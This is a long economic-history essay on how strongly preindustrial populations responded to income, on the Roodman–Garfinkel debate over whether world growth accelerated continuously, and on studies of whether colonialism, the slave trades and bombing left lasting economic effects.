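The estimated response of population to income depends on how many days a year people worked. Daily wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, but the economic historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that people worked far fewer days after the Black Death. If so, yearly income rose by only 70%, and the same change in population growth implies a stronger response to income.

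Historians still disagree about working days, and the estimate of *δ* depends on them. Converted to yearly figures, the estimate is 0.003 if working days were constant and 0.009 if they changed as Humphries and Weisdorf think. The first is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the second has a 95% range of 0.005 to 0.014.

Bouscasse and colleagues write that doubling income raised population growth by about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. The lower figure should be nearer 2, because 3 points is the effect of a 2.7-fold rise in income. Either way, doubling income raised annual population growth by well under one percentage point.

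These numbers determine how long the effects of a plague last. Let *x* be ln(*y*/*ȳ*), the gap between income and its zero-growth level, and suppose productivity is constant. Population then grows at the rate *δx*. Each 1% of extra population lowers income by about *α*%, so the gap shrinks at the rate *αδx*, which gives

*x*(*t*) = *x*(0) × e^(−*αδt*)

The gap halves when e^(−*αδt*) equals one half, so

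half-life = ln 2/(*αδ*)

With a slope of 0.70, the half-life is about 330 years if *δ* is 0.003 and 110 years if it is 0.009. The published figures, which use more exact values, are 356 and 115 years. By 1860 the half-lives had risen to 560 and 240 years, because land mattered less and so extra people lowered wages by less.

Steady progress also raises income much further when population responds weakly to income. The next table shows this premium for the two English estimates, using the earlier formula, ln(*y*/*ȳ*) = *g*/(*αδ*), where *α* is now the exponent on land, about 0.5.

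| Productivity growth per decade | Long-run income relative to *ȳ* if *δ* = 0.009 | If *δ* = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 2% | 1.6 times | 3.4 times |
| 3% | 2.0 times | 6.4 times |

Income rises slowly. With *δ* at 0.009, productivity growth of 3% a decade raises income by about 40% in the first 115 years and by nearly 70% over 230 years.

This makes the rise in van Zanden and Bolt's English trend much easier to reconcile with the Malthusian model. A lasting increase of 0.15 to 0.4 percentage points in yearly productivity growth would eventually produce that rise, instead of the almost three points otherwise needed.

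The weak response also undermines Voigtländer and Voth's argument that technical progress was too slow to explain western Europe's income gains between 1500 and 1700. If *δ* was 0.009, technical progress of less than 0.2% a year would have raised income by 30% in two centuries. War and disease may still have contributed, but technical progress alone becomes a more plausible explanation.

The response may have been stronger than Bouscasse and colleagues estimate. They find that England's population suffered repeated bad shocks from the early fourteenth century until about 1500. If disease kept killing people, the income needed to keep population constant was higher, and a slow recovery is poor evidence of a weak response. Their model includes plagues but treats each decade's shocks as independent of the previous decade's, which is a poor fit for nearly two centuries of mostly bad shocks.

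### Estimates for England and elsewhere

Two older studies of England after 1540 also found slow adjustment. Ronald Lee and Michael Anderson estimated a half-life of 107 years, and *From Malthus to Solow* (Crafts and Mills, 2009) estimated 431 years. Crafts and Mills found that low incomes did not raise deaths and that births stopped responding to income in the mid-seventeenth century. They also found no sign that a larger population sped up technical progress, which counts against the idea that population growth and technical progress reinforce each other, at least within one country.

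Crafts and Mills later reached a very different result in *The Race Between Population and Technology* (2020). They estimate that a 10% rise in earnings raised births by about 9% and lowered deaths by about 4% between 1570 and 1760. For 1761–1850, they get a half-life of just 26 years. They used better data on yearly earnings, but most of the change comes from the method. The new model lets births and deaths in one year depend on those in earlier years, so it includes effects that build up over time.

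That is a sensible change, but it produces implausible results for the earlier period. With births and deaths at about 30 per thousand people, their figures for 1570–1760 imply a half-life of five or six years. Births could not bring wages down that quickly, because a baby born in a good year would not compete for a labourer's job until more than a decade later. The half-life is probably too short because of their estimate that 1% more people lowered wages by about 3%. That estimate is imprecise and more than four times the slope that Bouscasse and colleagues get from the Black Death.

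The same objection applies to the strongest estimates for Europe as a whole. On VoxEU, an economics website, Madsen, Robertson and Ye report half-lives of 11 to 12 years for 17 countries between 900 and 1870. But they also report that incomes closed 2% to 3% of the gap each year, which would mean a half-life of 23 to 35 years.

Deseau (*Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World*, 2023) criticises earlier studies for filling gaps in their data by interpolation. Interpolated figures contain no new information about how quickly a population adjusted, so he uses the figures as they appear in the original sources. For eleven countries between 1000 and 1800, he finds that incomes took 121 years to move halfway back to their usual level. Separate population data for 18 countries give 125 years. Random errors in such data usually make adjustment look faster than it was, so they cannot easily explain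 why he finds it so slow.

| Study | Place and period | Half-life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Bouscasse and colleagues, constant working days | England before 1760 | 356 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, changing working days | England before 1760 | 115 |
| Lee and Anderson | England, 1540–1870 | 107 |
| Crafts and Mills, 2009 | England, 1540–1870 | 431 |
| Crafts and Mills, 2020 | England, 1761–1850 | 26 |
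| Deseau, incomes | Eleven countries, 1000–1800 | 121 (95% range 72–391) |
| Madsen, Robertson and Ye | 17 European countries | 11–12 |

Deseau also concludes that half-lives of around 120 years were the most common, but he bases this on 1,000 economies simulated with a Malthusian model. The model was built to match a few European countries, so the simulations are not independent evidence about the rest of the world. His estimates for individual countries use real data but are very imprecise. Adjustment seems to have been faster in Poland than in the Netherlands, and the French estimates are consistent with both fast and slow adjustment. Applying his formula to other researchers' estimates gives half-lives of 58 years for Germany, 84 for Denmark and either 48 or 100 for Sweden, depending on the study.

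A short half-life does not prove that population growth lowered incomes. Deseau estimates that Spanish incomes adjusted in less than 50 years. But Prados de la Escosura, Álvarez-Nogal and Santiago-Caballero, in *Growth Recurring in Preindustrial Spain*, find that population and output per person tended to rise and fall together over nearly 600 years. They describe Spain as a frontier economy with land to spare. If so, extra people did not make Spaniards poorer, and something else must have brought incomes back down.

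In 1609 Spain began expelling the Moriscos, descendants of Muslims who had converted to Christianity. In *Economic dynamics in the Malthusian era* (2016), Eric Chaney and Richard Hornbeck studied the effects in Valencia. Total output in former Morisco districts fell and output per person rose, as the Malthusian model implies. But these districts did not converge with others until as late as 1786. A half-life of 115 years would leave about a third of the original gap after 177 years.

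Chaney and Hornbeck suggest that extractive institutions and cultural differences contributed to the delay, so it may not reflect a weak response to income. If landlords took most of the extra output, the peasants who remained had little more to spend on children.

Evidence from villages in Aragon supports this suspicion. Marco-Gracia and Guerrouche (2020), in *Une perspective malthusienne du repeuplement après l'expulsion des Morisques d'Espagne, 1610-1800*, compared five resettled villages with three neighbouring villages that had no Moriscos to expel. The settlers married earlier, fewer of them stayed single, and their numbers grew faster. But more of them moved away and, judging by their wills, they were poorer than their neighbours. Births increased even without higher incomes, and migration then removed some of the extra people.

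Overall, a half-life of about a century seems the best guess for England, with a plausible range from perhaps 60 years to several hundred.

### Weak over centuries, strong over millennia

Malthusians can accept a slow response because they are explaining stagnation over thousands of years. If a gain in income has a half-life of 115 years, less than 1% of it remains after a thousand years. With a half-life of 356 years, about 14% remains.

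The same holds for steady progress. DeLong roughly estimates that technology improved by 5% per century before 1500. Without population growth, this would have made people more than eleven times richer over 5,000 years. If population responded to income as strongly as the English estimates suggest, income would have levelled off at 12% to 36% above the level at which population stays constant.

Slow feedback also explains why some societies stayed rich for so long. DeLong simulated a Malthusian economy subject only to random shocks. In one run, living standards rose for 500 years and then crashed into a dark age, and little happened for the next four centuries. A historian of that imaginary society would probably look for causes of its golden age beyond chance. Rome's prosperity therefore does not necessarily refute Malthus, although the simulation does not show that it was random.

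Over a few centuries, however, population growth was too weak to keep people poor on its own. If English productivity had grown by 2% a decade from 1250 to 1600, as it did later, income in 1600 would have been 50% to 85% higher than without that growth, even after population had responded. Wages around 1600 were close to their 1300 level mainly because productivity had not grown.

The Malthusian explanation requires slow technical progress as well as population growth. Population growth can explain why small improvements did not add up over millennia, but not why they were so small, which is the more important question for England before 1600. The argument for the very long run also depends on population tending to rise with income. The estimate with constant working days does not establish this, but the other evidence makes a response of exactly zero unlikely.

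### England before 1688 and 1760

If productivity growth began around 1600, the Glorious Revolution of 1688 cannot have started it. Bouscasse and colleagues find, in the simplest version of their model, that productivity rose by 34% between 1600 and 1680. It grew by 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810. Growth did not accelerate much after either the Civil War or the revolution.

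The date is less certain than the headline result suggests. The simplest version gives a 59% probability that growth began before 1640 and a 73% probability that it began before 1680. The fuller versions also make 1600 the most likely date. But Bouscasse and colleagues considered only dates between 1550 and 1800, so they could not have found an earlier start.

The date does not identify a cause either, because several changes fit the timing reasonably well. By 1600, Henry VIII had confiscated the monasteries' land, printing had made books much cheaper, and more farmers had secure rights to their land. London also grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably because of foreign trade.

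Because growth began before the machines of the 1760s, accounts that start with those machines have to explain why it accelerated. Bouscasse and colleagues assumed a break in 1810 instead of estimating its date, so their study is a poor test of when the acceleration came. But it helps explain why wages hardly rose at first.

Crafts and Mills calculate that population could grow by 0.4% a year before 1760 without lowering wages, and by 1.5% a year afterwards. With Bouscasse's figures, dividing productivity growth by the exponent on land gives similar rates, about 0.4% a year before 1760 and 1.7% by the mid-nineteenth century. This agreement is reassuring because the two studies' estimates of how strongly population responded to income differ widely.

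England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce most of this increase in a simulation where yearly incomes rose because people worked more days. However, the simulation contains no plagues, so part of its population growth comes from fewer deaths rather than higher incomes. Crafts and Mills put more weight on earlier marriage and the decline of epidemic diseases such as smallpox, which together added over one percentage point to yearly population growth. They estimate that without these changes, real earnings in 1840 would have been 93% higher.

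At first, industry benefited many workers by preventing a fall in wages. Between 1770 and 1840, the population of industrial Lancashire grew by about 370%, yet real wages for farm labourers there rose by 23%. In rural Dorset, the population grew by only 80%, but farm labourers' real wages fell by a quarter.

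## Whether growth was already accelerating before 1800

English productivity began to rise around 1600, after more than three centuries without growth. But England had less than 1% of the world's people, and techniques had been improving elsewhere for thousands of years, so this may not have been a new start for world growth. If Kremer is right that more people have more ideas, world growth had been speeding up since at least the start of farming, and the Industrial Revolution was a late part of that acceleration. The rival view is that growth was slow and irregular until something changed it within a few centuries. Both views are about growth in total output, which includes population growth, and both rely on the same few dozen estimates.

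### One curve through 12,000 years

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, made the most careful case for continuous acceleration by fitting a single formula to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He wrote the paper in June 2020 but posted it on the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, so its data end before the pandemic. In outline, the formula is

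growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B* + *δ* + random shock

Here *y* is world output, *s* sets the general pace, and *δ* is a constant drift, which turns out to be a tiny yearly loss. The exponent *B* measures how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy. Growth is hyperbolic if *B* is above zero and, apart from the shocks, exponential if *B* is zero. The simplest version of Kremer's theory has a *B* of one. Roodman estimates a *B* of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time output becomes about 3.5 times as large.

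The shocks have lasting effects, because a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's plain-language account, shows 20 simulations of the fitted model starting in 10,000 BC. Output explodes by 3000 BC in one of them and has still not done so by AD 5000 in others. Growth can therefore accelerate continuously even if the date of the take-off depends heavily on chance.

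Without shocks or drift, the time left until the formula reaches infinity is

1/(*B* × growth rate)

For 2019, the formula gives a growth rate of 7.1%, which leaves about 25 years before output explodes. With the shocks included, the median date of the explosion is 2047, and the estimated chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Other choices of data give median dates between 2041 and 2073.

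The tiny probability is calculated on the assumption that the formula is right. When Roodman included estimates back to one million BC and yearly data after 1950, the fitted model gave early humans a 98% chance of never taking off. He thinks the infinities are a sign that the economy is less stable than standard theory assumes, and he does not expect infinite output. In one of his simulations, explosive growth uses up natural resources and output collapses to zero.

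### The forecast and the record

World growth since 2019 has been well below 7% a year. It was 3.3% in 2024, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in its *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025). Later IMF figures, reported in the Australian Industry Group's *Global forecasts July 2026* (2026), are 3.5% for 2025 and a projected 3.0% for 2026. Roodman's fitted line reaches $500 trillion, in 1990 dollars, in 2037. If output has grown by about 3% a year since 2019, it is now around $90 trillion and would have to grow by 17% a year to reach that level by 2037.

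Because the model's shocks are so large, a few slow years are weaker evidence against it than this gap suggests. With Roodman's estimates, a typical shock at the 2019 level of output changes that year's growth by about ten percentage points. Averaged over seven years, the typical deviation is still nearly four points, so growth of 3% instead of 7% or 8% is not very surprising. The steadiness of growth is harder to reconcile with the model. In Roodman's data, growth stayed between 2.9% and 4.3% every year from 2011 to 2019.

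For each date, the next table compares the formula's growth rate, leaving out drift and shocks, with average growth until the next date. Both columns are calculated from Roodman's estimates, except for growth after 2019.

| Date | World output (billion 1990 dollars) | Growth from the formula | Growth until the next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 78 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000 | 120 | 0.21% | 0.17% |
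| 1500 | 274 | 0.33% | 0.19% |
| 1700 | 397 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1820 | 741 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870 | 1,128 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1913 | 2,767 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950 | 5,318 | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| 1990 | 27,133 | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 2019 | 73,640 | 7.1% | about 3% |

The formula captures the general rise, but it errs in the same direction for long periods. Growth was slower than the formula predicts until 1700, faster from then until 1990, and slower again after that, which is what we would expect if a smooth curve were fitted to a one-off transition.

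Roodman fitted his model only to data up to 1700 and simulated what came next. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even after he added the earlier high figures to the data. A formal test rejects the model's assumption that the errors are independent of one another. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past.

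Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson explains a further weakness of the forecast in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. The model calculates growth from the size of the economy and takes no direct account of recent growth rates. It therefore starts from 7% growth, as if the slowest part of the acceleration were already over. In the original model, the median date at which growth reaches 30% a year is 2043. Starting from actual world growth of about 3.5% moves that date to around 2075, and starting from 2%, the recent rate in the richest economies, moves it to 2110 or later.

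Davidson also doubts that the old mechanism still works, because the demographic transition ended the feedback from output to population. For this reason alone, Roodman's curve could describe the past well and still forecast the future poorly.

### How much anyone knows about ancient populations

Garfinkel's critique, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, addresses the past rather than the forecast. He finds very little evidence that growth was accelerating before the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, mainly because the early data are so poor. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

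The agreement between several data series is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they share sources. Kremer and Roodman both took their early figures from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Newberry notes that Maddison also drew heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their methods, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In *We do not know the population of every country in the world*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane calls many of their estimates little more than guesses. He adds that they often inferred a population from their view of the local economy, which makes the figures a poor test of any theory linking population to the economy.

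Roodman's early output figures add hardly any information to his population figures. He assumes an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC and, for dates without an income estimate, lets income rise and fall with population. As a result, average income in his series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although English wages rose sharply after the Black Death.

The population estimate for AD 1 is especially important because that date divides the long farming era in two. The table shows how the growth rates before and after AD 1 change with that estimate, using Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 425 million in 1500.

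| Population in AD 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Yearly growth, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.023% |
| 400 million | 0.046% | 0.004% |

Published estimates of the population in AD 1 run from 170 to 400 million, and Kremer's is at the bottom of the range. If the true figure was about a third higher, growth did not accelerate between the two periods, and if it was higher still, growth slowed. Ending the comparison in 1700 instead of 1500 somewhat strengthens the case for acceleration, because the population in AD 1 would then have to be about 290 million for growth not to have accelerated.

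Roodman tested whether errors in the data would change his results by lowering all his output figures, the oldest by the most, and then raising them in the same way. The median date of explosion moved only to 2050 in the first case and 2043 in the second. But this test shifts every early figure in the same direction. The forecast is robust to that kind of error, but the test doesn't show that growth was accelerating before 1500, because that finding could depend on an error in the AD 1 figure alone.

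Garfinkel also estimated *B* from the old population data. With figures up to 1700, he got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth (*B* = 0) and almost reaches Roodman's estimate. *B* became clearly positive only when he added data from about 1750 on. Giving longer periods more weight made *B* positive earlier, but mostly because of one observation, the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC.

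Adding the modern data does not solve the problem, because a one-off jump in the growth rate also produces a positive *B*. If a population stayed constant until 1700 and then grew by 2% a year, growth would be zero at the initial population and 2% at every higher one. A regression would show growth rising with population, even though the only change in the growth rate was the jump in 1700.

### Charcoal, bones and genes

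Archaeologists can estimate ancient populations without relying on McEvedy and Jones. Radiocarbon dating measures how long ago a plant or animal died. If many pieces of charcoal and bone from a region date from the same century, more people probably lived there then. Older remains are more likely to have disappeared, so researchers have to correct for this.

Many of the regional studies Garfinkel looked at show a large burst of population growth, which the studies often link to the start of intensive farming. In many of them, population then levels off or falls. During the few thousand years around a burst, population grew about as fast as it did worldwide between AD 1 and 1500 by the usual estimates. If so, the pace of growth after AD 1 was not new. Garfinkel worked from published graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own, and he put the chance that such data are useless for this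 question at about one in three.

Christiano, who defends continuous acceleration, trusts these data less. When people settle down, they build different houses and leave different rubbish, so the number of datable remains can jump without a similar jump in population. He also points out that no single invention or event explains the bursts in different regions. Researchers may be calling farming "intensive" from whenever population began growing quickly. Roodman was more impressed and called the radiocarbon evidence his favourite part of Garfinkel's work.

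Regional bursts of population growth, even if real, don't show that world population grew in bursts. If China, Europe and Mexico each had one sudden burst, but thousands of years apart, their combined population could still rise quite smoothly. A smooth world curve is therefore poor evidence that growth was smooth in any region.

In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, however, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly find that prehistoric populations grew by about 0.04% a year over most of the last 12,000 years, roughly the rate in the second row of the table above. They also find that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers of the same period. Such steady growth would fit poorly with Kremer's model, and also with Hanson's, in which farming made the economy grow more than 200 times as fast. But a long-run average can include short bursts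 of faster growth, so the finding does not contradict the regional graphs.

The best single record may be China's, because its governments counted people for two thousand years. Christiano considers it the only series that should count as evidence on its own. He thinks a noisy accelerating curve fits it well, while Garfinkel finds the better data at least slightly inconsistent with such a curve. They also disagree about China's population boom in the eighteenth century. Christiano thinks it suggests that China's growth was accelerating too, and that China might have industrialised within a few centuries of Europe. Garfinkel attributes the boom largely to maize and potatoes, which let farmers use poor land, and cites estimates that Chinese income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840. Falling incomes make it less plausible that an industrial revolution was approaching, though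 they do not rule out one five hundred years later.

Geneticists can use genetic data to estimate an "effective population size", which reflects genetic diversity. A commenter on Garfinkel's post pointed out that this measure can fall while the number of people rises, for example when one group wipes out another and then multiplies. Garfinkel accepted that such data are probably weak evidence about growth.

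### Is the smooth curve the simpler theory?

When data are this poor, the choice between theories depends largely on which seemed more plausible beforehand. Christiano prefers the smooth curve because it is simpler. Roodman's model has four adjustable numbers. Hanson's three modes need about eight: a growth rate and a starting size for each mode, and the sharpness of each of the two transitions.

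A good fit is weaker evidence for a theory that has more adjustable numbers. Suppose a theory allows growth to jump in any one of a hundred centuries but gives no reason to expect one rather than another. Before we look at the data, each date gets only a hundredth of the theory's probability. To compensate, the best date has to make the data a hundred times as likely as a rival theory with nothing to adjust does. Christiano adds that growth after 1500 sped up over several centuries, whereas in a simple sequence of exponentials the growth rate should change more abruptly.

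Garfinkel replies that he suspects growth before the modern era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its rate, and that he is not committed to neat exponential curves. He also sees no reason why a transition that spread from country to country should look sharp in world totals, especially when crops from the Americas were raising populations at the same time. This is reasonable, but it makes his view harder to test, because irregular growth with a rough upper limit could produce almost any curve.

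Garfinkel's positive case for a transition relies more on historical evidence than on fitted curves. He notes that most prominent economic historians believe there was one, and that the Industrial Revolution was remarkably local if world population caused it. The contrast between the two Koreas also shows that barriers other than a small population can hold growth back, and that removing them can make growth jump. Garfinkel also argues that growth in imperial China came mostly from new crops, land reclamation and larger markets. If invention contributed little, even a real rise in the growth rate would not confirm Kremer's explanation.

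Roodman answers that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that larger populations also try out more institutions and cultural practices. This saves the theory but makes it less specific, because "technology" then covers nearly everything that could have started a transition.

Christiano accepts that there could have been a real jump in growth when farming began. If total food is the sum of what people find and what they grow, and only the amount they grow is increasing, growth picks up quickly once farming provides a large share. He knows of no equally clear reason for a jump around 1800.

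The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out in the discussion that each improvement stops adding to growth once everyone has adopted it. Growth looks continuous when improvements follow one another closely. Even a huge advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming. A new kind of growth could therefore have begun long before it appeared in the totals that Roodman and Kremer study.

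### What counts as a good fit

Roodman had two technical objections to Garfinkel's critique, and Garfinkel accepted both. One is that much of the critique tested whether *B* equals one, meaning that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. Finding that it doesn't would count against Kremer's original estimate, but any *B* above zero still means that growth accelerates towards infinity. If the growth rate doubles only when output more than triples, the acceleration is slower than when *B* equals one and harder to see in a few noisy figures.

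The other objection is that nobody can judge a fit without a theory of what chance errors look like. Without one, someone could defend any curve by attributing every difference from the population data to chance. Most statistical models assume that errors are independent, so a curve that is too low for ten observations in a row is probably wrong. Roodman's model makes such assumptions explicit, which allowed him to show that it fails. Nobody has tested Hanson's model this way, so its closer fit to the ups and downs of history is weaker evidence than it seems.

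Garfinkel then said he would be persuaded if an estimate of *B* based on accurate population figures from 5000 BC to 1700, with a sensible treatment of chance, were not significantly below 0.5. Nobody has such figures. The existing data are good enough to reject constant exponential growth over the whole 12,000 years, and they leave no doubt that growth was much faster after 1800 than before. They are not good enough to establish whether growth was already accelerating between the spread of farming and about 1500. The runs of errors in Roodman's model and England's flat productivity before 1600 both favour some kind of transition after 1700, but a long and irregular acceleration could have preceded it.

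### Why another jump remains possible

If the smooth curve is wrong, its forecast for the middle of this century loses its basis, but that does not mean growth will stay near 3%. On the transitions view, growth has already jumped at least once, probably twice, for reasons that people at the time did not foresee. Cold Takes argues that a future explosion would still be plausible on this view, though the case for it would be somewhat weaker. Garfinkel thinks that a forecast based only on past jumps should put the chance of at least one more above 50%, with no particular date.

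How soon to expect another jump depends on whether we measure the time between jumps in years or in doublings of output. One commenter on Garfinkel's post traced much of his disagreement with Christiano to this choice. If a jump is equally likely in any year, two in 12,000 years imply a chance of about 2% per century. But a jump may instead be equally likely in each doubling of output, since each doubling adds roughly as much new activity as all of earlier history. In Roodman's data, output has doubled between 15 and 16 times since 10,000 BC, and more than half of those doublings came after 1500. Two jumps in that many doublings imply a chance of about 40% per century if the economy grows by 3% a year, or about 17% if growth slows to 1%, because doublings would then take three times as long.

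Two events are far too few to show which measure is right. Counting doublings also gives more weight to the recent past, when growth has not accelerated. World output has doubled almost four times since 1950. By Roodman's formula its growth rate should have more than quadrupled, but it is lower now than in the 1950s.

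## Whether past events leave lasting marks on economies

There is only one world economy, so the history of world output is a poor test of whether early accidents have permanent effects. Countries and towns provide many more cases. Suppose two similar places went through different events centuries ago. If they still differ because of those events, their outcomes depend on history, but if the difference has disappeared, the effect was temporary.

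The lasting effects of past events are hard to isolate because places also differ in climate, soil and access to the sea, which change little. A harbour that made a town rich in 1400 may still make it rich now. Income per person in 1500 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in countries' incomes in 1998, as Voth (2020) reports in *Persistence*, a survey of this research. But this correlation could reflect lasting geographic advantages as easily as past events. The more useful studies look for events that did not simply follow from geography.

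### Colonies and ancient technology

In a 2001 paper, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argued that disease shaped colonial institutions. Few Europeans settled where malaria and yellow fever killed most newcomers, and colonial rulers there concentrated on extracting wealth. In places where Europeans survived, they settled in large numbers and demanded secure property for themselves.

Across 64 former colonies, those where more early Europeans died had weaker protection of property in the late twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson estimated the effect of this protection on income, using only the differences in protection that settler deaths predict. By their estimate, the gap in protection between Nigeria and Chile would make Chile about seven times as rich as Nigeria. One objection is that the same diseases may still lower incomes directly. They replied that local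 adults had largely acquired immunity, but this is only partly convincing because malaria still kills many African children.

Their 2002 paper on the "reversal of fortune" compared about 40 former colonies. Those where a larger share of people lived in towns in 1500 tend to be poorer today, and an extra ten percentage points is associated with roughly half the income. A fixed geographic advantage cannot explain why places went from relatively rich to relatively poor. They again blamed institutions, arguing that Europeans had more to extract from rich, crowded colonies. However, the value of geography can change, since coal was worth little before people had steam engines. Voth also cites research showing that areas within Latin America that were once prosperous usually still are, so the reversal does not hold at every scale.

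Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong reached a nearly opposite result in 2010. They scored the technology of each country's territory in 1000 BC, at the time of Christ and in 1500, and found that places that were technologically advanced then are richer today. Voth objects that the scores for 1500 favour Europe, because they include separate points for crossing the Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and the Pacific, and many points for firearms. Voth also argues that technology in 1000 BC poorly predicts technology in the two later periods, so it is unclear how it could have affected modern incomes.

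The two results could both be true if people carried useful knowledge or habits with them when they moved. The area that is now the United States and Canada had no large states in 1500, but most people there today descend from people who lived under states. Voth reports that when Louis Putterman and David Weil accounted for ancestry, early farming and early states became much better predictors of present income. If so, a colony could overtake its neighbours because its population had changed.

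### The slave trades

*The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (Nunn, 2008) studies an event more clearly linked to the places it affected. Between 1400 and 1900, traders took about 12 million enslaved people across the Atlantic and another 6 million across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean.

Shipping records show where captives left Africa, but many came from further inland. Nunn combined them with sales records, church registers and other documents that give people's ethnic origins. If 100,000 people left from a coastal country, and the documents listed four people from there for every one from its inland neighbor, he would assign 20,000 of them to the neighbor. When he checked the method on three groups whose ports and origins he knew, it placed between 83% and 98% of people correctly.

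Among 52 African countries, those that lost the most people to the slave trades relative to their land area tend to be the poorest today. After controlling for climate, coastlines, former colonial rulers, religion and minerals, Nunn estimates that reducing slave exports by one standard deviation raises an average country's income from $1,249 to $1,864, or about 50%. Because Nunn measures exports in logarithms, this is a very large reduction, to about one forty-ninth as many people per square kilometre.

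He attributes the damage mainly to the way Africans captured other Africans. Villages raided one another, and people sold captives to buy weapons for defence. Courts began to punish crimes with enslavement. In 1526 King Affonso of Kongo complained to Portugal that kidnappers were taking even his relatives. Countries that exported more people had less centralised states in the nineteenth century and have more ethnic divisions now. Their incomes also fell further behind after independence, when governments could no longer rely on colonial administrations.

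These losses must have been severe to leave people poorer, because fewer people on the same land should have raised incomes. Nunn cites an estimate that Africa's population in 1850 was half what it would have been without the slave trades. In the one-good Malthusian model with *α* at 0.5, halving the population raises income per person by 41% until the population recovers.

Nunn finds that more prosperous societies sold more people, which counts against the explanation that the societies that sold the most were already poor and simply stayed poor. The most densely populated areas in 1400 tended to export the most people. The Portuguese found no suitable trading partners north of the Zaire river, but the Kongo kingdom to the south had a currency and well-developed markets. This evidence is good if the population figures are right, but they come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, and for some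 small countries Nunn had to divide regional totals according to where people lived in 1950.

Nunn also estimated the effect using each country's distance from the places that bought slaves, since Caribbean planters did not choose their islands based on which African states were weak. This method gives effects roughly two to four times as large. But when he controls for geography in all 52 countries, distance predicts slave exports so weakly that the 95% confidence interval for the effect has no upper or lower limit. The interval excludes zero when he leaves out islands and North Africa. Overall, his evidence that the slave trades did lasting harm is fairly good, but the size of the harm is very uncertain.

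### Cities that recovered

If chance events can lock an economy into one of several stable outcomes, a large enough shock should sometimes move it to another. In a 2002 paper, Donald Davis and David Weinstein tested this using the bombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War. If people lived in Hiroshima mainly because others already did, its destruction could have sent them elsewhere permanently, but if they lived there because of its harbour and river, they should have returned.

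Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War typically regained their former size relative to other Japanese cities within about 15 years, and even the atomic bombs did not permanently change where people lived. Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama found a slower recovery among European towns after the Black Death. On average, hard-hit towns regained their populations within about two centuries, and those with good farmland and trade routes recovered best.

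An economy's recovery from a shock is evidence against several stable outcomes only if the shock was large enough to cross the threshold between them. In the earlier schooling example, a society settles at either zero or 12 years of schooling, and the threshold is four. If a war cuts schooling from 12 years to six, the next generations receive 7, 8.5, 10.75 and then 12 years. If the war cuts it to three, schooling eventually falls to zero. Someone who saw only the recovery from six years might wrongly conclude that the society had just one stable outcome.

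The shock also has to remove whatever might keep the old pattern in place. Bombs destroyed houses but left property claims, roads and family ties, and survivors could reasonably expect their neighbours to come back. Such expectations can lead people to rebuild a city even if its location has no special advantage. Japan also kept its engineers and its knowledge of modern industry. Hiroshima's rebuilding is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a society loses its schools or courts.

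The study of European towns has a similar limit. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the Black Death changed the balance of power between lords and peasants. Such a change could persist even after a town regained its population.

In other cases, towns did not return to the best locations. Voth describes Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch's comparison of British and French towns after the fall of Rome. British towns collapsed almost completely, and when towns grew again in the Middle Ages, many were in new places with good access to rivers or the coast. French towns survived, often in worse locations, because no single generation wanted to pay to move them. Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin found a similar effect at American portages, where boatmen once had to carry cargo around rapids. Towns that grew up there remained important long after boatmen stopped needing the portages.

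Even a complete change of population may not erase old patterns. Königsberg, now Kaliningrad, lost its German inhabitants after 1945, and Soviet settlers replaced them. Yet the industries with many self-employed people in 1925 still had many in 2010. The researchers who found this suggested that the newcomers learned of local opportunities for small businesses and told their children. Voth thinks geography and the old factories, which the Soviets repaired, are a more likely explanation. I would be surprised if memories of business opportunities had survived four decades of central planning.

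### When neighbours count as separate evidence

Most studies that find lasting effects share a statistical problem, which Kelly (2019) describes in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. Rich towns usually have rich neighbours, so a map of incomes shows broad areas of high and low values. A map of something unrelated, such as medieval heresy trials, would show similar areas. Some areas on the two maps will coincide by chance, and each may contain dozens of towns. A standard test treats every town as separate evidence, so it finds a strong relation between two unrelated things.

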